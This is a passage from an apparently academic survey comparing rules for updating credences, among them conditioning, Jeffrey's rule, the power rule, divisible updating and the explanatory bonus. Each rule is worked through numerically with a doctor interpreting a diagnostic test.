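Richardson describes a learner who only partly trusts a report and mixes her old credences with the conditioned ones. If the doctor mixes them equally, as the halfway rule requires, her credence in a positive result becomes 0.5535. Jeffrey's rule with that credence gives 0.042 for the disease, the same as the halfway rule. So the halfway rule is reasonable for a report she half trusts, but not for a result she is certain of.

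Critics object that Jeffrey's rule depends on the order of the evidence. If one glance at the strip leaves the doctor's credence at 0.7 and another leaves it at 0.4, her final credence is whichever figure came last. Leitgeb and Pettigrew endorse the philosopher Marc Lange's reply that swapping the figures is not the same as swapping the experiences. A glance that raises her credence from 0.107 to 0.7 multiplies the odds on a positive result by about 19, while one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies them by only 3.5. If we describe each glance by its multiplier, the order makes no difference.

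Leitgeb and Pettigrew nevertheless reject Jeffrey's rule and propose another. Under their rule, the doctor considers all the credences that give a positive result 0.7 and adopts those with the lowest expected squared error, calculated from her old credences. This means adding equal amounts to the two positive cells and subtracting equal amounts from the two negative ones, stopping at zero. Her credence in the disease becomes about 0.30, compared with 0.053 under Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew consider it an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a credence from zero.

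They do not intend the rule for evidence learned with certainty. In that case they calculate error only over the possibilities the evidence leaves open, which leads to conditioning. They defend treating certain and uncertain evidence differently, but this has a strange consequence. On their account, a doctor who is 0.999 sure of a positive result should have a credence of 0.45 in the disease, but that credence should drop to 0.075 when she becomes completely sure of the result.

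Adding equal amounts to the remaining possibilities has worse faults as a rule for learning something with certainty. Suppose the doctor tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. Her credences in "ill and heads" and "healthy and heads" were 0.005 and 0.495, and each gains half of the excluded 0.5. Her credence in the disease jumps from 0.01 to 0.255, although the toss is irrelevant to the disease. The result also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she splits "healthy and positive" into two cells, by whether the patient is left-handed, a positive test raises her credence in the disease to 0.31 instead of 0.45.

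Squared distance causes these problems because it ignores the old odds. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies people who accept new information and otherwise stay as close as possible to their old credences. It shows that a large family of distances leads to Jeffrey's rule when the information fixes the probability of one proposition, and to conditioning when it makes that proposition certain. Each distance in the family depends on the ratio of new to old credence in each cell. Dukhovny's logarithmic measure belongs to this family, so his result needs a measure based on ratios, but not that exact one.

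The agreement does not hold for other kinds of information. Suppose a medical report says only that a full recovery is at least twice as likely as a partial one. Two people with the same prior can accept this report, use different distance functions from the family, and reach different credences. Dominiak and colleagues call both Bayesian.

### Rules that ignore the order of evidence

One might defend conditioning by pointing out that the order of the evidence doesn't affect the resulting credences. *Divisible Updating* (Cripps 2018) starts from a related property. An updating rule is *divisible* if a person reaches the same credences whether she takes in her evidence all at once or in parts.

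The halfway rule is not divisible. Suppose the doctor runs two tests that have the same likelihoods and are independent given the patient's health, and both come back positive. If both results come in one envelope, conditioning would raise her probability of illness to 64/163, or 0.39, so the halfway rule raises it to 0.20. If they come in two envelopes, the halfway rule raises it first to 0.042 and then to 0.15. In Cripps's example of waiting for a bus, two people who use a rule like this will disagree if one has updated during every minute of the wait and the other has just arrived and heard how long it has been.

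Cripps combines divisibility with three other conditions:

1. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis changes nothing.
2. The names of the possible results make no difference.
3. The rule is continuous, and suitable evidence can lead from any credences to any others, in exactly one way.

He proves that every rule satisfying all four conditions is Bayesian updating applied to transformed credences. The person applies some reversible transformation to her credences, conditions the results in the usual way, and then reverses the transformation.

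The power rule is an example. For a power of 1/2, the transformation squares the credences and rescales them to add up to 1. The doctor's odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9,801. Conditioning on a positive result makes them 8 to 9,801, and taking square roots gives 2.83 to 99, as before. After a second positive result, the squared odds are 64 to 9,801 and her actual odds are 8 to 99. She therefore needs two positive results to reach the odds that conditioning would give her after one, but the order and grouping of the results make no difference.

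Conditioning is therefore not the only order-independent rule, and an order-independent rule may not even be sensible. In a 2020 revision of the paper, Cripps describes what he calls bad Bayesian updating, where the transformation swaps the credences in the two hypotheses. This rule is divisible, but under it evidence for one hypothesis raises the credence in the other. The doctor would treat 0.99 as her credence in the disease, condition on the positive result, and swap back. Her credence in the disease would fall to 0.0013.

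Conditioning is the only rule left once Cripps requires that the possible new credences average out to the old ones. The power rule fails this requirement, and the halfway rule satisfies it but isn't divisible. Cripps finds the requirement about averages harder to explain and motivate than divisibility. For problems with more than two hypotheses, his revised paper requires only that the old credences be a weighted average of the possible new ones, with any weights, provided that the rule is also continuous and leaves certainties alone.

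### What the power rule gives up

Economists use the power rule to describe people who underreact to evidence, with a power below 1, or overreact to it, with a power above 1. The rule may describe these people accurately, but anyone who recommends it has to accept that it breaks requirements that conditioning meets.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, identify such conditions. They consider someone who knows the stated likelihoods of a signal, and they assume that her choices before and after the signal maximize expected utility by some set of credences. They then add five axioms:

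1. Suppose a signal came from one of two sources, chosen by lottery. If she would prefer one option to another whichever source it was, she prefers it without knowing the source.
2. Only the likelihoods of the signal she received matter, and the relative credence of two hypotheses does not depend on its likelihood under a third.
3. Multiplying all the likelihoods of the signal by the same number changes nothing.
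4. Adding the same amount to every likelihood makes the signal less informative. If she preferred an option before the signal, and would still like it at least as much after the informative version, she prefers it after the weaker version.
5. Some evidence can change her mind.

With at least four hypotheses, conditioning is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. Noor and Yang also classify the main rival rules by which axioms they can break. A rule the economist David Grether used in 1980, which includes the power rule, can break the first and fourth. The halfway rule belongs to a model by Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, which can break only the second.

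The first axiom is the hardest to give up. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, and the doctor gives each a credence of 1/3. The laboratory tosses a coin to choose between two tests. The first test is positive in 64% of patients with A, 16% with C and none with B. The second is positive in 64% of patients with B, 16% with C and none with A. The result is positive, but the doctor doesn't know which test the laboratory used.

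Under the power rule, her credence in C would be 1/3 whichever test she knew it was. While she doesn't know, the three likelihoods are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, and the rule gives C only 0.26. An opponent can buy a bet on C from her for 0.26 of the prize, tell her which test it was, and sell the bet back to her for 0.33. She is certain to lose about 0.07 of the prize. Conditioning gives C a credence of 0.2 whether or not she knows which test it was.

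The same case shows how free information can do harm. The doctor would now decline a bet on C that costs 0.30, because it is a bad bet by her present credences. Once she hears which test the laboratory used, she will accept it. Information never has negative value under conditioning, but according to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) it can under Grether's rule and under divisible updating.

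So the power rule is worse than conditioning for someone who takes the stated likelihoods at face value. Its users could reply that they don't take them at face value, but then they need to explain what they believe instead.

### Likelihoods that are not probabilities

Statisticians sometimes have no probability model for their data, only a measure of how badly each hypothesis fits, called a loss. In *generalized Bayes*, they multiply the old weight of each hypothesis by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, η = 1 gives Bayes' theorem and η = 1/2 gives the power rule.

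McAlinn and Takanashi ask when the result of a loss-based update can be called a belief. They prove that the update is ordinary conditioning only if some set of likelihoods would yield the same posterior for all possible data. In other cases, they interpret the output as a rule for choosing at random among options, which balances expected loss against departure from a default, and they call it a decision posterior. The meaning of a loss does not determine η, so the analyst has to choose it.

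A similar freedom exists outside probability, in possibility theory, which takes the larger of two values where probability would add them and always gives the most plausible hypothesis the value 1. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) derives an updating rule for these values in two ways. One requires that no information be lost or created, and the other adapts a set of axioms for loss-based updating. Both give the same formula, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the largest such product instead of their sum.

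If the doctor gives health the value 1 and the disease 1/99, a positive test turns these into 0.1 and 0.8/99. Dividing both by 0.1 gives health 1 and the disease 8/99, or 0.081. Conditioning gives the same ratio of 8 to 99, although these values don't add up to 1 and don't obey the addition axiom.

Neither derivation determines the power to which one should raise evidence that comes from a loss. With a power of 1/2, the disease would get 0.029 instead of 0.081. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif argue that data cannot determine the power, since "one cannot learn how well one knows something". A genuine probability model of the data, they add, does have a definite scale. The doctor's 0.8 and 0.1 are credences in test results, and her credences in a positive and a negative result must add up to 1 under each hypothesis. The square roots of those credences do not, so she can't treat the choice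 between the credences and their square roots as a choice of units.

### Almost any rule as Bayesian

A person who seems to break the rule of conditioning may be following it with likelihoods of her own. Dominiak and colleagues show that she can be described this way exactly when her old credences are a weighted average of her possible new ones, with every weight above zero. This is a weak requirement. If she might learn any proposition about the possibilities, she meets it if learning a proposition never lowers her credence in a possibility it allows and always lowers her credence in one it excludes.

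The doctor can receive only two results, so for her we have to check the average directly. The table shows what test a Bayesian would have to believe in to share her credences in the disease:

| Rule the doctor follows | Probability of a positive result if ill | Probability of a positive result if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Power rule | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Explanatory bonus | 0.79 | 0.04 |
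| Halfway rule | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Imaging | Any value | The same value |
| Equal additions | None | None |

No such test exists for equal additions, because both results raise the credence in the disease above 0.01, and two numbers above 0.01 cannot average 0.01.

Dominiak and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule imposes essentially no structure on how people respond to information if nobody specifies how the information arises. The rule still constrains the doctor in the worked example, who has already accepted likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1, so their result doesn't make it empty, as a sceptic might think. If a colleague who uses the power rule shares those likelihoods, he has the problem with the three diseases. If he believes the test is less reliable, he is conditioning too, with different likelihoods. He and the doctor then disagree about the test, and they could settle this by examining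 the laboratory's records.

Noor and Yang describe a reasonable way for people to arrive at their own likelihoods. They drop the third axiom and keep the others. The person must then act as if the signal came from the stated source with some fixed probability and from an alternative source otherwise. If the doctor assigns a probability of 0.1 to the machine being stuck on "positive", her likelihoods become 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, and a positive result raises her probability of disease only to 0.042.

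If the stated likelihoods were ten times smaller, 0.08 and 0.01, a trusting doctor would still reach 0.075, but this doctor would reach only 0.016, because a result that is rare when the machine works is more likely to have come from a faulty one. Similarly, a text message asking for money is more suspicious if it seems to come from a brother who hardly ever sends texts. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which people updated less, on average, when a signal was rarer under both hypotheses. An observer who assumed that these people trusted the stated likelihoods would call them irrational, but they may have been conditioning.

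### The explanatory bonus

Many philosophers hold that people should believe the hypothesis that best explains what they observe. Van Fraassen sketched, and argued against, a rule that would apply this idea to credences. Igor Douven made the rule precise and defended it. He claims only that conditioning is not always best, not that his rule is always better. Pettigrew (2020), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, reviews his case and rejects it.

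Pettigrew first points out that conditioning already favours good explanations. An urn holds three balls, either two violet and one green or the reverse, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. If someone draws a violet ball, the first hypothesis explains it better, and conditioning raises that hypothesis to 2/3. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for the better explanation would raise it to 0.72. A person can also give a higher prior to hypotheses that she thinks explain more. So the dispute is only about whether a good explanation deserves a bonus on top of these advantages.

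Van Fraassen objected that anyone who plans to use the bonus is open to the sure loss that Lewis described. Douven answered that they can avoid it by choosing a different prior over hypotheses and evidence together, from which conditioning gives the same results as the bonus. For the doctor, this would mean acting as if the test detected 79% of cases and gave 4% false alarms. Pettigrew replies that such a prior conflicts with the known rates of 80% and 10%. The doctor should use those rates, because credences should match known chances.

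Douven also argued that a sure loss needs such an unusual series of bets that other benefits of the bonus might make up for the risk. Pettigrew's answer is Brown's result that, by her prior, no plan for updating leads to better expected decisions than conditioning, which he extends to a lifetime of decisions. The doctor's case illustrates it. Suppose treatment does 9 units of good to an ill patient and 1 unit of harm to a healthy one, so that it is worth giving at a credence above 0.1. With the bonus she will treat after a positive result, and by her morning credences the expected benefit is

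0.008 × 9 − 0.099 × 1 = −0.027

She would do better not to run the test at all. Douven objects that we care about how well a rule actually works, not how well we expect it to work. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a painkiller. We choose the one with the least expected pain because we can't know in advance which will actually leave us in the least pain.

Douven's most interesting evidence comes from computer simulations. An urn contains ten balls, each violet or green, and the eleven possible numbers of violet balls start with equal credence. In each simulation, the computer drew a ball and replaced it 500 times, and it ran 1,000 simulations for each composition of the urn. For each rule, Douven looked for the draw at which credence in the true hypothesis was most likely to rise above 0.9 for the first time. That draw came earlier with the bonus than with conditioning for every composition,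 even when the credence also had to stay above 0.9 for the remaining draws.

Pettigrew doubts that this speed is worth much, and compares it with a silly rule that leaves credences unchanged until the tenth draw, then permanently assigns probability 1 to the urn having as many violet balls as there were violet draws. If half the balls are violet, this rule settles on the truth in about 25% of runs and on a falsehood in the rest. Measuring only how soon a rule reaches the truth leaves out what happens when it goes wrong.

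The bonus also tends to favor a hypothesis too strongly on little evidence. After a single violet ball, the best explanation is that all ten balls are violet. Conditioning raises the probability of that hypothesis from 0.09 to 0.18, while a bonus of 0.1 raises it to 0.32.

The bonus can also make credences depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose someone draws one violet and one green ball from the urn with three balls, and applies a bonus of 0.1 to each draw in turn. Her credence that most of the balls are violet will be 0.46 if the green ball came last and 0.54 if the violet one did. Douven's version gives the bonus to the best explanation of the total evidence, not just the latest draw. Here the two hypotheses explain the total evidence equally well, so they share the bonus. To remove the effect of order completely, she would have to remember all her evidence and start again from her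 original prior each time.

Another problem with a fixed bonus is that its effect grows as the evidence becomes less probable. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin ten times while she waits for the result, and includes the exact sequence in her evidence. The sequence has a probability of 1/1,024 whether the patient is ill or healthy, so it should make no difference. But including it divides the 0.008 and the 0.099 by 1,024 while the bonus stays at 0.01, so her credence in the disease after a positive test rises from 0.15 to 0.99. A defender could make the bonus proportional to the probability of the evidence, which would solve this problem but not the one about treatment.

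Someone who needs a quick verdict can update by conditioning, without a bonus, and act once her credence reaches 0.8 instead of 0.9. She will make more mistakes, as she would with the bonus, but she can work out from her credences how many to expect.
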